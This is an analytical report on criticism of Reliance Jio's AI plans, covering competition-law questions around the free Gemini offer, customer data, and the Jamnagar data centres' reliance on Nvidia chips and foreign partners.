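# Criticism of Reliance Jio's AI plans: market power, foreign suppliers and deadlines

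## What Reliance is building and who owns it

Reliance Industries is the most valuable company on India's stock exchanges. It started in textiles and polyester and grew through oil refining and petrochemicals. Under its chairman, Mukesh Ambani, it has since added shops, a mobile network and television. In August 2025 it announced a subsidiary, Reliance Intelligence, to build artificial intelligence for India. The plan covers both the data centres that AI runs on and the services that consumers, companies and public bodies would use. Ambani promises to cut the price of AI as his mobile network, Jio, cut the price of internet data. In February 2026 he pledged about $110 billion over seven years towards the plan.

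Much of the criticism starts from the number of Indians Reliance already serves. Jio had 542.4 million customers on 30 September 2026, more than a third of the population, according to EconoTimes' *Jio Platforms Raises $3.2 Billion in IPO as Shares Debut* (2026). The article *Can Mukesh Ambani pull off his biggest gamble yet* puts Jio's share of the telecoms market at over 45%, though that is a press figure and the telecom regulator's count may differ. Reliance Industries' *Webcast & Transcript* (2026), from the results call of 30 October, reports that Reliance Retail has close to 20,000 stores and more than 400 million registered customers, and that the streaming service JioHotstar has 440 million users a month. These groups must overlap a good deal, since their combined total is close to India's whole population.

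Refining and chemicals are still Reliance's largest source of profit. In the quarter to September 2026, they brought in about 40% of the group's operating profit (before interest, tax and depreciation), while Jio brought in about 36% and the shops about 10%.

Jio's customers give it a firmer advantage in distribution than in training data. It already bills half a billion people and can put a new product in front of all of them. Some commentators also see these customers as a source of training data. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Can Reliance Be the Backbone of India's AI Economy?* put Jio's share of global data traffic at 8% and called it a "priceless training ground" for AI. That seems too hasty, because most of the videos and messages Jio carries are encrypted, and carrying them does not give it a dataset it can train a model on.

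### Data centres, chips and services

At its annual meeting in June 2026, Reliance presented a family of AI services that it says it is designing to work in 22 Indian languages. JioBharatIQ is a general assistant, AI Vyapar is for small merchants, and three more cover health, schooling and farming. Reliance also demonstrated an AI agent that joins an ordinary phone call when a customer says "Hey Jio", without the customer downloading an app. The agent can transcribe up to ten speakers, send everyone a summary afterwards, or order food during the call. Reliance Industries promised it to all Jio customers later in 2026. A rival that makes only an app would find this hard to copy because it doesn't own the network that carries the calls.

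Services like these need compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Running a trained model to answer someone's question is called inference, and a popular service does it millions of times a day. Most of this work happens on GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, is the main supplier. Google makes a competing chip, the TPU, for its own data centres.

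Large numbers of such chips draw as much electricity as a town, so the industry measures a data centre by the power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (1,000 MW). Reliance is building its main site at Jamnagar in Gujarat, and estimates that the first 120 MW there could support the equivalent of more than 200,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Megawatts measure the electrical supply, which can be connected long before the building is full of working chips.

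Reliance describes its AI plans as "sovereign", which loosely means AI that a country can run and govern for itself. People disagree about whether only the data must be domestic, or also the site and its owner, or the chips and models as well. Reliance has not published a definition that settles this, but it appears to use the word for projects that rely on foreign chips or models. In Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Google Partner to Accelerate India’s AI Revolution* (2025), the phrase "sovereign compute" appears in the same passage as a deal for wider access to Google's TPU chips. In Business Today's *Reliance Intelligence is building a sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar* (2026), Akash Ambani, Mukesh Ambani's son and the chairman of Jio's network company, uses the word for a site whose first chips are Nvidia's. The group's venture with Meta, the American owner of Facebook, offers businesses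 "sovereign" AI that draws on Meta's models.

Reliance uses "sovereign" to mean that the machines are in India, in an Indian company's buildings and under Indian governance, regardless of where the chips and models come from. Part of the dispute over the label comes from readers taking it to mean Indian-made technology, which is more than Reliance is claiming.

### Who owns what

Two separate companies in the Reliance group are carrying out the AI plan, and press reports often confuse them. Jio Platforms (Jio) is the telecoms and digital company and has had outside shareholders since 2020. The other company is Reliance Intelligence.

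Jio Platforms' draft prospectus of 19 June 2026 listed Reliance as the holder of 66.43% of the company's shares, an affiliate of Meta as the holder of 9.98%, and Google as the holder of 7.73%. Jio then issued up to 270 million new shares and listed on 28 October. EconoTimes reported that no existing shareholder sold shares, so the new shares slightly reduced every earlier holder's percentage. The last column below calculates the new percentages from the share counts, assuming that none of the earlier holders bought more in the sale. No post-listing filing has been found to confirm these figures.

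| Holder of Jio Platforms | Shares (millions) | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance Industries | 5,937.8 | 66.43% | about 64.5% |
| Meta affiliate | 892.3 | 9.98% | about 9.7% |
| Google | 690.9 | 7.73% | about 7.5% |
| Other earlier investors | 1,418.1 | about 15.9% | about 15.4% |
| Buyers of new shares | up to 270 | none | about 2.9% |

Reliance clearly has control. Entrepreneur India's *Reliance Deepens AI Push with Meta and Google Partnerships* (2025) reports that Meta paid $5.7 billion for its stake in 2020 and Google paid $4.5 billion, and that Google also got a seat on Jio's board. That seat is not obvious in the June prospectus, which lists a board of Mukesh Ambani, his three children, one other non-executive director (Manoj Modi) and five independent directors, and describes none of them as a nominee of Google or Meta.

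Reliance Intelligence is a wholly owned subsidiary of Reliance Industries, according to the parent's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of the Securities and Exchange Board of India* (2026), a notice to the stock exchanges dated 25 February 2026. Meta's stake is in a company one level further down, Reliance Enterprise Intelligence, which issued new shares to two buyers that day. Reliance Intelligence paid ₹596.6 crore (a crore is ten million) and ended up with 70%, and Meta's subsidiary Facebook Overseas paid ₹256.6 crore for 30%. The headline of NewsDrum's *Facebook picks 30% in Reliance Intelligence* wrongly places Meta's stake in Reliance Intelligence, though the article itself names the correct company. An April release from Reliance Enterprise Intelligence (2026) repeats the 70/30 split and says the venture's purpose is to sell AI to Indian businesses.

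Meta therefore owns 30% of a joint venture and, judging by the filing, no part of Reliance Intelligence itself. The venture is also small, with the two payments totaling about $90 million, less than a thousandth of the $110 billion Ambani has pledged.

The name "Jio Intelligence" is a second source of confusion, because it suggests that the AI arm belongs to Jio. Press coverage of Ambani's February pledge used it for the business that would build gigawatt-scale data centres, but neither the February notice nor the summary of Jio's draft prospectus mentions a company by that name. At the June meeting, Reliance presented the Jamnagar data centre as the work of Reliance Intelligence. That company could not have been held through Jio in February, because it was wholly owned by Reliance and outsiders held a third of Jio. "Jio Intelligence" is most likely a brand name or a loose way of referring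 to Reliance Intelligence.

The Jio name does not reliably show which Reliance company owns a business. JioMart, for instance, is the online arm of Reliance Retail. Jio Platforms does not control how other Reliance companies use the "Jio" trademark, and it lists this among its ten main internal risks.

Investors who bought Jio shares in October bought a stake in the network and customer base, but no direct stake in Reliance Intelligence or its data centres. The AI services need Jio's customers to succeed, so Jio and Reliance Intelligence will have to do business with each other, and the terms will decide which shareholders gain. The same people are involved on both sides. Mukesh Ambani chairs both Reliance and Jio, and Akash Ambani, Jio's managing director, also spoke for the Meta venture when it appointed its chief executive. Because Jio is now listed, Indian rules bar Reliance from voting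 in favour of Jio's material dealings with Reliance's other businesses, which leaves those votes to Meta, Google and the other shareholders.

Two American companies, Google and Meta, have further interests in the plan. Google supplies the AI subscription that Jio customers get free for 18 months. Meta will rent space at Jamnagar, where Reliance has agreed to build it a 168 MW data centre, according to Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar Gujarat* (2026).

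### Reliance's own case

Ambani said in February 2026 that India "cannot afford to rent intelligence", meaning that a country which buys all its AI from abroad lets others set the price and terms. At the June meeting, Reliance Industries presented AI self-sufficiency as a national mission alongside energy self-sufficiency, and cited wars and broken supply chains as reasons to move quickly. The comparison is a natural one for Reliance, which runs one of India's largest energy businesses. It also has some merit, because disruptions to oil shipping in 2026 have affected Indian refiners.

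Reliance told shareholders that the biggest hurdle for AI in India is that compute is scarce and expensive. A start-up or university that cannot get time on good chips can train or run very little, however able its engineers are. If compute is the main hurdle, Reliance is well placed to help because it has cash, land and its own solar power. But it offered no figures to show that compute holds Indian developers back more than, say, a shortage of funding or of good data in Indian languages. The claim is plausible, but Reliance has a commercial interest in making it because it is about to sell compute.

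Jio entered the mobile market in 2016 with free service and made data very cheap. Reliance now says it will make AI "dramatically more affordable" by the end of the decade. It plans to do this partly by running models on computers inside the phone network, close to the user, so that even a cheap handset (Jio sells one at ₹999, about $11) can offer advanced AI. Reliance set no target price, so it will be hard to judge in 2030 whether it kept the promise. The comparison with mobile data is also imperfect, because Reliance can lower the cost of buildings, electricity and delivery to the customer but has much less influence over the price of the chips it buys from Nvidia.

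Reliance says that Jio builds its AI in Indian languages from the start, while global companies build in English and translate later. It says this gives a Marathi-speaking farmer or a Tamil-speaking student an AI that thinks in their own language. Its description of the competition is out of date, since the big American models learn from many languages at once. The plan makes more commercial sense, because hundreds of millions of Indians would rather speak to a machine in their own language than type to it in English. A company that has sold them phone service for ten years has good reason to get this right.

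Reliance is also open about its foreign partners. It told shareholders in June that no company can build the future alone, and that the right course is to combine the best global technology with Indian infrastructure and "India-first governance". That position is coherent, and many governments with no chip industry of their own have reached a similar one. But it is hard to reconcile with the line about renting intelligence, because a company that buys Nvidia's chips and offers customers Google's models still relies on foreign suppliers for the parts that are hardest to replace.

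Critics of the plan make four main complaints. Competition lawyers and digital-policy researchers fear that Reliance will extend its power in telecoms and retail into AI. Academics and digital-rights campaigners object to one private company holding so much nationally important computing capacity. Technology writers and some Indian developers say that a project built on American chips and models should not be called "sovereign". Financial analysts and business journalists doubt that the project will be ready on time.

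## The free Gemini plan: can Jio carry its market power into AI?

On 30 October 2025, Google and Reliance Intelligence announced that Jio customers on unlimited 5G plans could get Google's AI Pro subscription free for 18 months. Many commentators compared the offer with Jio's free launch in 2016. They fear that Jio, which won the mobile market by giving service away, will now use its mobile customers to win the AI market.

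### What the offer includes

AI Pro gives users higher limits on Gemini, Google's AI assistant, along with image and video generators, the research tool NotebookLM and two terabytes of online storage. Woodward and Ben-Yair (2025), in *Partnering with Reliance to bring the best of Google AI*, valued the package at about ₹35,100 (roughly $385), which is 18 months at a list price of about ₹1,950 a month, according to Xiaomi's *Jio Benefits*. This valuation is a poor measure of what most customers gained, because few people on a ₹349 phone plan would otherwise spend more than five times as much on AI.

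At first only customers aged 18 to 25 could claim the subscription. Jio had lifted the upper age limit by 10 November, according to Free Press Journal's *Reliance Jio Extends Free 18-Month Gemini AI Pro Offer To All Users* (2025). Business Today's *Jio-Google Gemini Pro offer expanded to all unlimited 5G users* (2025) reported that Jio and Google formally opened the plan to everyone on unlimited 5G later that month and added the newer Gemini 3 model. Customers still had to be adults and to keep a plan of ₹349 or more active throughout.

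Jio had closed the offer to new prepaid customers by mid-November 2026, according to *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users* (Chouhan, 2026). It now gives them a subscription to the design service Canva, worth up to ₹4,000 according to Odisha Diary's *JIO AND CANVA Join Forces To Put The Power Of Ai Creativity* (2026). People who had already claimed AI Pro keep it for the full 18 months if they stay on a qualifying plan. The first free periods therefore end around 30 April 2027, and the last around May 2028.

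Google, which also owns a small stake in Jio, gained a quick way to reach a very large number of new users. Harveen Singh Chadha of the Indian AI company Sarvam thought the storage was the clever part, predicting in Analytics India Magazine's *The Heavy Price of Free AI in India* that people who had filled it would rather pay than delete or move their files. The offer gave Jio's customers a reason to stay on its ₹349 plans, and Reliance Intelligence became a strategic partner for Google's cloud business, according to Storyboard18's *Jio, Google roll out free Gemini Pro plan worth ₹35,100* (2025). Google's announcement does not disclose whether Jio pays anything for the subscriptions, which would matter in a predatory pricing claim.

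### The precedent of 2016

Jio launched on 5 September 2016 with free calls and data, and extended the free period until 31 March 2017, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Penetrative Pricing*. Jio had about 72 million customers within four months. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Indian data prices had fallen 95% by 2019. Conventus Law (2017) lists twelve operators in the market at the time of Jio's launch offers. Only three large private operators remain: Jio, Bharti Airtel and Vodafone Idea.

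Jio was only part of the reason other operators disappeared. Several were small or heavily in debt before it arrived, and Vodafone and Idea survived by merging. But it is hard to believe that so many would have gone so quickly if Jio, backed by Reliance's money, had not spent months charging nothing.

Airtel, then the market leader, complained to the Competition Commission of India (CCI) in February 2017. It accused Jio of predatory pricing and Reliance of using its wealth to eliminate competitors. The CCI rejected the complaint on 9 June 2017 without ordering an investigation.

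The CCI's reasoning depended on whether Jio was dominant, because Indian law prohibits predatory pricing only by companies that are already dominant. The CCI defined the market as wireless service to end users in each of India's 22 licence areas, or "circles". Airtel had the largest national share, at 23.5%, while Jio had 6.4% nationally and no more than 7% in any circle. Airtel pointed out that Jio held half or more of the available spectrum in two frequency bands, but the CCI answered that government caps already limited how much any operator could hold.

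The CCI also rejected the argument about Reliance's wealth. According to Bar and Bench, it held that "mere investments" by a parent company did not amount to using a dominant position, particularly as the parent provided no telecoms service itself. It added that treating such investment as anti-competitive would discourage new companies from entering markets. Competition Policy International reported that the CCI saw no problem with free service unless a dominant company offered it in order to exclude competitors.

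That was a reasonable reading of the law, and customers gained a great deal from cheap data. But market shares reflect past sales, and a test that applies only once a fast-growing company is dominant will not protect the competitors it displaces before then.

In 2018 the telecoms regulator went further in Jio's favour, with a rule that let Jio keep its low prices but stopped its larger rivals from cutting theirs to match. An appeal tribunal overturned the rule as "artificial protection" for a newcomer. One defence of Jio, published by Wolters Kluwer, is that it never raised prices to recover its early losses. That defence is weaker now because Jio has raised its tariffs several times since 2019, although Indian mobile data is still cheap by international standards.

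### Would a complaint succeed now?

A complaint about the Gemini plan would rest mainly on section 4 of the Competition Act, which bans the abuse of a dominant position. ICSI, the professional body for India's company secretaries, sets out three steps: define the market, show that the company is dominant in it, and show conduct that the section lists as abuse. No complaint about the Gemini plan to the Competition Commission of India (CCI) is publicly known. The CCI dismissed a complaint against Jio in July 2026, but that complaint also named more than 4,500 other firms and lacked specific evidence, according to *Relief for Reliance Jio, Anti-Competition Complaint Against It Dismissed* (Malik, 2026).

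Products belong to the same market if consumers treat them as interchangeable. Under a 2023 amendment in India Code's *The Competition Act, 2002* (2002), they can also belong together if suppliers could easily switch between making them. The CCI has already defined the market for mobile service, but a market for AI assistants is harder to define. Gemini competes with ChatGPT, but people also ask search engines many of the same questions. The CCI would also have to decide whether free and paid assistants compete with each other. A wider market would make any one company's share smaller.

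**Dominance** is now much easier for a complainant to show. Jio's share of telecoms has risen from 6.4% to over 45%, according to the press figure, and it is no longer a new entrant. Market share alone does not prove dominance, which the Act defines as the strength to act independently of competitive forces or to sway the market in one's own favour. Airtel is still a large rival, and Jio may be dominant in some telecom circles but not in others. Even so, a complainant would have a good chance of showing dominance in telecoms in at least part of the country. It could not show that Jio dominates AI assistants, because Jio's own products there are new.

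Splitting the work between Jio and Reliance Intelligence would not protect Reliance, because the CCI could look at the two companies together. Section 4, as reproduced in ICAI's *Prohibition of abuse of dominant position*, covers a "group" as well as a single enterprise.

The Act defines **predatory pricing** as selling below cost to reduce competition or eliminate competitors. Under rules from May 2025, cost generally means average variable cost, according to Storyboard18. For an AI assistant, that is mainly the computing needed to answer each question, not the large sums already spent on training the model. The CCI has also defined a broader measure that includes such sunk costs.

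A free subscription could fall below either measure, but Google runs Gemini. If Google bears the loss, the complainant would have to show that Google is dominant in AI assistants. If Jio pays Google, Jio's product is a ₹349 phone plan with AI included, and the plan as a whole may still cover its costs.

The ₹35,100 price tag would not help a complainant either, because the Competition Commission of India's *General Statement* (2025) on the new rules rejects market value as a measure of cost. The statement does make a complaint easier in one respect. It confirms that nobody has to show that the company could recover its losses later, which some of the Commission's earlier decisions had treated as part of the test.

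**Bundling.** The CCI tests for tying by checking whether a seller makes customers take one product to get another, has market power over the product they want, and affects a significant amount of trade. Bhandari (2025), in *Assessing the Nine Anticompetitive Practices Under the Draft Digital Competition Bill*, notes that the CCI has no formal test for looser kinds of bundling. The Gemini plan doesn't fit the tying test well, because customers can buy the phone plan and never activate Gemini. They do have to buy a Jio plan to get Gemini free, so the offer may do more to protect Jio's phone business from Airtel than to help Jio expand into AI.

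Jio would fare worse under an American test that Bhandari describes. The test subtracts the whole discount on a bundle from the price of the product that competitors also sell. Bought separately, a ₹349 recharge and a month of AI Pro would cost about ₹2,299. Jio charged ₹349 for both, so the discount was ₹1,950 and the effective price of the AI was zero. A company that sells only an AI assistant and has any costs could not profitably match that. But the CCI has not adopted this test, and the result depends on a list price that few Jio customers would have paid.

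Section 3 of the Act also covers tie-ins and exclusive deals between companies at different stages of supply. Since 2023 the section has excluded agreements with end consumers, so a complainant would have to challenge the contract between Google and Reliance rather than Jio's terms for its customers. An exclusivity clause would strengthen that case considerably, but Google's announcement doesn't mention one.

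Section 4 also bars a company from using dominance in one market to "enter into, or protect" another. This rule comes closest to covering what critics fear, and it would require Jio to be dominant in telecoms but not in AI. In 2017 Reliance had brought money to a new market, whereas Jio now brings an app and a billing relationship with half a billion people.

Gemini is Google's product, so Jio did not itself enter the market for AI assistants by giving it away. The argument would be much stronger if Jio gave away its own assistants in the same way. It plans to release several, including the call agent and the AI version of its MyJio app that India TV News' *Reliance Jio introduces Smart MyJio Assistant, AI-powered calling and TeleFrame Home platform* (2026) describes. The switch from Gemini to Canva shows how easily Jio can change the product it promotes.

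**Harm** is still the hardest part to prove. In another 2017 case, the CCI held that harm to competitors matters only if it also leads to harm to consumers. A complainant would need evidence either that Jio's customers had abandoned other assistants or that competitors could no longer reach them, and also that users ended up with worse or more expensive services. Some of the most useful evidence will be how many people keep AI Pro once they have to pay. The first users won't have to make that decision until about May 2027.

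A strong complaint could also stall over which regulator should hear it. When Jio brought a cartel complaint against Airtel, Vodafone and Idea, the Supreme Court held that the telecoms regulator should settle the technical questions before the CCI took up the case (Sikri, 2018).

The telecoms regulator may also be able to act more directly, by ordering operators to offer a cheaper plan without an AI subscription. It issued a similar order in September 2026, requiring them to sell plans with calls and texts but no data, according to Hindustan Times' *Airtel, Jio, Vodafone Idea must offer voice, SMS-only plans from October 21* (2026).

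The draft Digital Competition Bill, a tougher law, would have set rules in advance for the largest digital companies and restricted nine practices, including bundling. Bhandari, whose research was partly funded by Google and Amazon, objects that it would have condemned a bundle because of who offered it, even if the company was simply more efficient. In August 2025 he described the draft as "recently withdrawn", so the Gemini plan began without it. That October, the CCI published a study of AI and competition in which it discussed bundling among other risks and encouraged companies to audit their own AI systems. The study places no new legal duties on Jio.

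### Competing offers and Indian start-ups

Other companies were also giving AI away. Airtel had already offered its customers Perplexity Pro, a paid AI search service, and OpenAI had just made ChatGPT Go free in India. Google was also giving AI Pro to eligible students, according to Republic World's *Reliance Jio Announces Free Google AI Pro Subscription to Users*. These offers would help Reliance in a legal case, because section 4 makes an exception for discriminatory prices or conditions that a company adopts to meet competition. Airtel's own offer also makes it awkward for the company to complain this time.

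Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, sees the competing offers as part of the problem. He told Analytics India Magazine that telecoms companies were becoming "digital power brokers", with Jio steering its customers to Gemini and Airtel steering its own to Perplexity. His criticism has some merit because many people never change a default, and Gemini will have been the first AI assistant for some Jio customers.

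But an assistant is easy to change. A Jio customer can install ChatGPT in a minute and use it alongside Gemini, whereas switching mobile networks in 2016 required a new SIM card. ChatGPT Go renews at ₹399 a month after the free year, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). That is about a fifth of AI Pro's list price. Moving two terabytes of photos is much harder, as Chadha saw, but that difficulty ties customers to Google rather than to Jio.

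Users have also benefited. A student on a ₹349 plan got 18 months of a leading AI model and a large amount of storage at no extra cost. Even if prices rise later, that will have been worth something, as cheap data was after 2016.

The Indian founders who spoke to Analytics India Magazine were milder than Gogia. Ankush Sabharwal of CoRover.ai expected some short-term effects on start-ups, mostly while they worked out their position and possible partners. He wanted foreign companies to build and invest in India instead of treating it as a market or a source of data. Ashutosh Singh of RevRag.AI worried about relying too heavily on Western technology companies, a concern about where the AI comes from rather than about Jio's market power.

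Neither founder accused Reliance of breaking competition law. That is only weak evidence that they see no problem, because a start-up may one day want Reliance as a customer or distributor. The companies with the most to lose are those trying to sell a general assistant to Indian consumers, but they would have faced free products from OpenAI and Perplexity even without Jio's plan.

### What Reliance could do with its customers' data

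Competition lawyers also worry about data. Reliance's businesses hold different records about many of the same people. A mobile operator has records of who its customers are, whom they call, roughly where they go and what they spend on recharges. Reliance Retail can record what its registered customers buy, and JioHotstar can record what its viewers watch. If Reliance matched these records, it would have an unusually detailed picture of several hundred million Indians.

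Such a picture would be of little use for training a language model, which learns mainly from text, speech and images. It would be more useful for advertising, or for an assistant that could suggest purchases based on a customer's known habits. A competing start-up could not easily collect the same information.

There is no public evidence that Reliance has combined the three sets of records for AI or used them to train a model. Jio has promised to focus on privacy and consent in its new AI services. Its call agent deserves the closest attention, because transcripts of everyday conversations in Indian languages would be valuable training material. Customers will need to know whether Jio keeps these transcripts and how it uses them.

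With the Gemini plan, the more immediate flow of data is to Google. Its standard terms for personal accounts let it use conversations with Gemini to improve its models unless the user switches this off. Several critics suspected that the free offers were partly a way to collect training data, and Google's terms would allow that.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does not stop companies in the same group from sharing data. Where they rely on consent, they must request it for a specific purpose and collect only the data that purpose requires. Giving Jio an address to get a SIM card does not count as agreeing to let a shopping assistant use it. But Jio could ask its customers for new consent in an app they already use, and many would probably tap "agree" without reading the request.

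Competition law also offers protection. In 2024 the CCI fined Meta ₹213 crore over a WhatsApp policy that made users accept data sharing with Meta's other businesses, and an appeal tribunal upheld the fine in 2025. If the CCI found Jio dominant in telecoms, it could apply similar reasoning to a Jio policy that gave customers no choice about sharing their data.

The data protection law has been slow to take effect. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to meet most of their duties. The main protections are therefore due to begin in May 2027, just after the first free Gemini subscriptions run out.

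## The Jamnagar data centre: private control and foreign suppliers

Reliance owns the world's largest oil refinery at Jamnagar, on the coast of Gujarat. The group already has land, power lines and construction teams there, and it is now adding data centres. Some critics say that foreign companies will have too much control over the site, while others worry about Reliance's own control.

### Two projects on one site

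In Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM- 19 June 2026* (2026), Akash Ambani called Reliance Intelligence's own project at Jamnagar, which starts with 120 MW, "India's sovereign AI backbone". Reliance is also due to deliver a 168 MW data centre for Meta by mid-2028, which Meta will use for its own services and AI work worldwide. Reliance Industries did not use the word "sovereign" when it announced the Meta deal.

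The 120 MW phase and the Meta project are almost certainly separate. DeshGujarat's *First 120 MW phase of Jamnagar AI data centre to go live* (2026) reports that Mukesh Ambani announced the phase in February 2026, four months before the Meta deal. On the October results call, Reliance Industries' finance chief, V. Srikanth, said that 44 MW was under way and "another 120-megawatt" would take longer. He said Reliance was "in addition" building a site for a hyperscaler (a giant computing company), which would pay for its own GPUs. He did not name Meta or Jamnagar, but his description of Reliance's part (the building, electricity and telecoms) matches the Meta agreement.

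The table shows who would control each layer of the two projects.

| Layer | Reliance's own project (first phase 120 MW) | Meta's data centre (168 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Reliance | Reliance, with Meta as tenant |
| Power | Reliance, from its planned solar farms in Kutch | Reliance, from renewable sources |
| Chips | Reliance, which buys them from Nvidia | Probably Meta |
| Cloud software | Reliance for its own hosting, Google for its cloud region | Probably Meta |
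| Models | Customers' own models and Meta's Llama | Meta |
| Users | Indian consumers, companies and public bodies | Meta's services worldwide |

Meta's building accounts for 58% of the two projects' combined 288 MW. Indian Chemical News' *Reliance and Meta partner to build India's first AI-enabled data centre* (2026) reported that Meta would lease the whole building and pay the operating costs. Reliance said only that Meta "will lease capacity", which could leave room for other tenants.

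The lease is sensible business for Reliance, which will collect rent while Meta apparently takes the risk that its chips go out of date. Constantin (2026), in *Meta strikes its first India data-centre deal with Reliance*, attributes the deal to hyperscalers' search for cheaper power and land. But the lease will do little to ease the shortage of compute that Reliance described to its shareholders. Reliance Industries said in its annual report that its data centres would bring down the cost of AI "for every Indian citizen", but serving Instagram users in Brazil from a data centre in India does not lower that cost.

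Reliance has its best claim to self-sufficiency in power, although it is not yet self-sufficient. In June it promised to run its own project entirely on solar power from Kutch, a district across the gulf from Jamnagar. On the October call, Karan Suri, speaking for the group's new energy business, would not say that Reliance had installed its first solar module, and he expected transmission links in early 2027. Any chips that start running before then will need electricity from elsewhere. A solar farm in India produces about a quarter of its maximum output on average, so supplying 120 MW around the clock would take nearly 500 MW of panels, plus batteries for the night.

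Meta gets only part of its clean power in India from Reliance. It is also backing nearly 1,000 MW of renewable energy with two other Indian suppliers, according to The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026).

Google also plans a cloud region at Jamnagar dedicated to Reliance, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced at Reliance's annual meeting in August 2025. A cloud region is a group of data centres from which a company rents out computing and software. Akash Ambani's June 2026 summary of the Google partnership covered the free Gemini subscription but not the cloud region. The only chips he mentioned for the first 120 MW were Nvidia's, so Google's region may need separate capacity.

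### How far the "sovereign" label holds

"Sovereign" can mean control over data, operations or supply. Reliance's own project would give Indian customers a good deal of control over their data, some over operations and almost none over supply.

For a bank or a ministry, control over data means deciding who can read it and knowing which country's courts can demand it. Reliance's hosting would provide most of this control, because an Indian company would hold the data in India and Nvidia does not need to see what its chips process.

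A cloud that Google operates would be weaker on this point, because American law can require American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, examines what five large American companies sell as "sovereign". Microsoft and Amazon have promised European customers that they will contest orders to suspend service and will pay compensation if data is unlawfully disclosed. The study treats these promises as an admission that the companies' technical controls do not remove customers' exposure to American law. It also describes clouds run by a local partner. Either Google or a local partner could operate the Jamnagar region, so a cautious customer would want to know who runs the machines and who holds the encryption keys.

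Control over operations means deciding who uses the machines and being able to keep them running. Reliance would have this control, and its customers would have some of it if Reliance keeps its promise of "full model transparency and portability". That presumably means a customer could inspect the model it uses and move it to another host. Business Today reported that Akash Ambani told shareholders that businesses would keep ownership and control of their AI models.

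That promise is realistic for Llama, because Meta publishes the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A customer can keep its own copy, and Meta cannot switch it off. Transparency would still be partial, since Meta does not publish the full training data, and it could decide not to release later models in the same way. Google keeps Gemini's weights to itself, so the promise could not cover Gemini in the same sense. Moving to a host without Nvidia chips would also take work, because a lot of AI software depends on Nvidia's programming tools.

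Portability would protect customers from Reliance as much as from any foreign supplier, because a company that can take its model elsewhere is harder to overcharge. But so far it has only been promised in a speech. Customers will need contracts that give them the right to export their data and models at a reasonable cost.

Hosting in India does not give Reliance control over supply, meaning the ability to get next-generation chips, spare parts for its current ones, and new AI models. Its first chips are Nvidia GB300s, which a Taiwanese company manufactures, and no company in India makes a substitute.

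The service Reliance proposes to sell can therefore fairly be called "sovereign hosting", but not "AI self-sufficiency", the national mission Mukesh Ambani described in June.

### What the United States could withhold

If Nvidia stopped supplying Reliance, the chips at Jamnagar would keep working. Nvidia has said its chips contain no kill switch. But Reliance could lose access to new chips, replacements for failed ones, software updates and technical support, and the site would fall behind over a few years.

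A cloud service can stop much faster. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. The case is a good argument for Reliance's plan to run its own machines and against depending on Google's cloud region for anything essential.

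The American government's main tool is export control. It can require a licence to sell advanced chips abroad, and it can put individual buyers on a restricted list. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited India to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips through 2027, apart from sales under special approvals. Reliance's first fleet might have used up most or all of that. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, which left ordinary Indian buyers without a national cap. That may no longer hold, because Meinhardt and colleagues cite a Reuters report from March 2026 that Washington was considering new rules, possibly including investment requirements.

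Other countries have already faced American limits on chip exports. According to the Stanford study, controls on Nvidia chips badly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. The United Arab Emirates had closer ties to Chinese technology companies, and the Biden administration restricted chip exports to it in 2023. In a Carnegie Endowment article, *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) says the Emirates then cut back their Chinese ties and moved their security standards closer to America's.

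India is on better terms with Washington than the Emirates were then, and a complete cut-off seems unlikely. A threat to delay licences during a trade dispute is easier to imagine. Reliance has faced such pressure before, when American sanctions on Russian oil companies forced it to change where it buys crude.

### Bargaining power instead of self-sufficiency

The government's own AI programme, IndiaAI, also depends on foreign suppliers. Launched in 2024, it gives researchers and start-ups access to a shared pool of GPUs. In early 2026 the pool had 38,000 GPUs, all from American companies, according to Joshi. Her criticism concerns Indian policy in general and does not mention Reliance. It would be unfair to expect Reliance to avoid this dependence when the government cannot do so with public money.

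Joshi thinks most countries cannot achieve full AI sovereignty. She recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country builds what it can at home and spreads its remaining dependence across several partners. Her example is a supercomputer planned for India with Emirati money and American chips, under Indian data rules. Reliance's project is much the same, except that the money is Indian.

The Stanford study similarly found that few companies selling "sovereign" AI use the term to mean fully domestic, and that the American offerings often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. Nvidia has done much to popularise the term, and reportedly gets about $30 billion a year, or 14% of its revenue, from sovereign AI. Its usual partners are national telecoms companies, which install its chips and sell computing to local customers. Reliance closely fits this pattern. Buying from Nvidia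 makes a country less reliant on American clouds but more reliant on one American chip designer.

That can still be a good trade, because a company can buy a chip once and use it for years, while a cloud supplier can stop providing its service.

Defenders of the plan can also argue that hosting American companies could give India leverage. According to Joshi, the Emirates improved their position by hosting American supercomputers and investing in American companies. Meta's lease could help India in a similar way, since an American company with a large data centre at Jamnagar would have a reason to argue against measures that damaged its landlord.

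The comparison with the Emirates has limits, though. Meta has far larger sites in the United States and could do without 168 MW in Gujarat. The Emirates also bargained as a state, through sovereign wealth funds and G42, an AI company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser. Reliance would bargain for its shareholders, and it might not use any influence in Washington to get chips for Indian universities or its competitors.

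### How much of India's compute would Reliance hold?

Reliance has not said how many GB300s it is buying, only that the first fleet is equivalent to more than 75,000 H100s. It expects the full 120 MW to be equivalent to 200,000. Both figures are for inference, where new chips do especially well because they can use less precise arithmetic that H100s do not support. Their advantage in training would usually be smaller.

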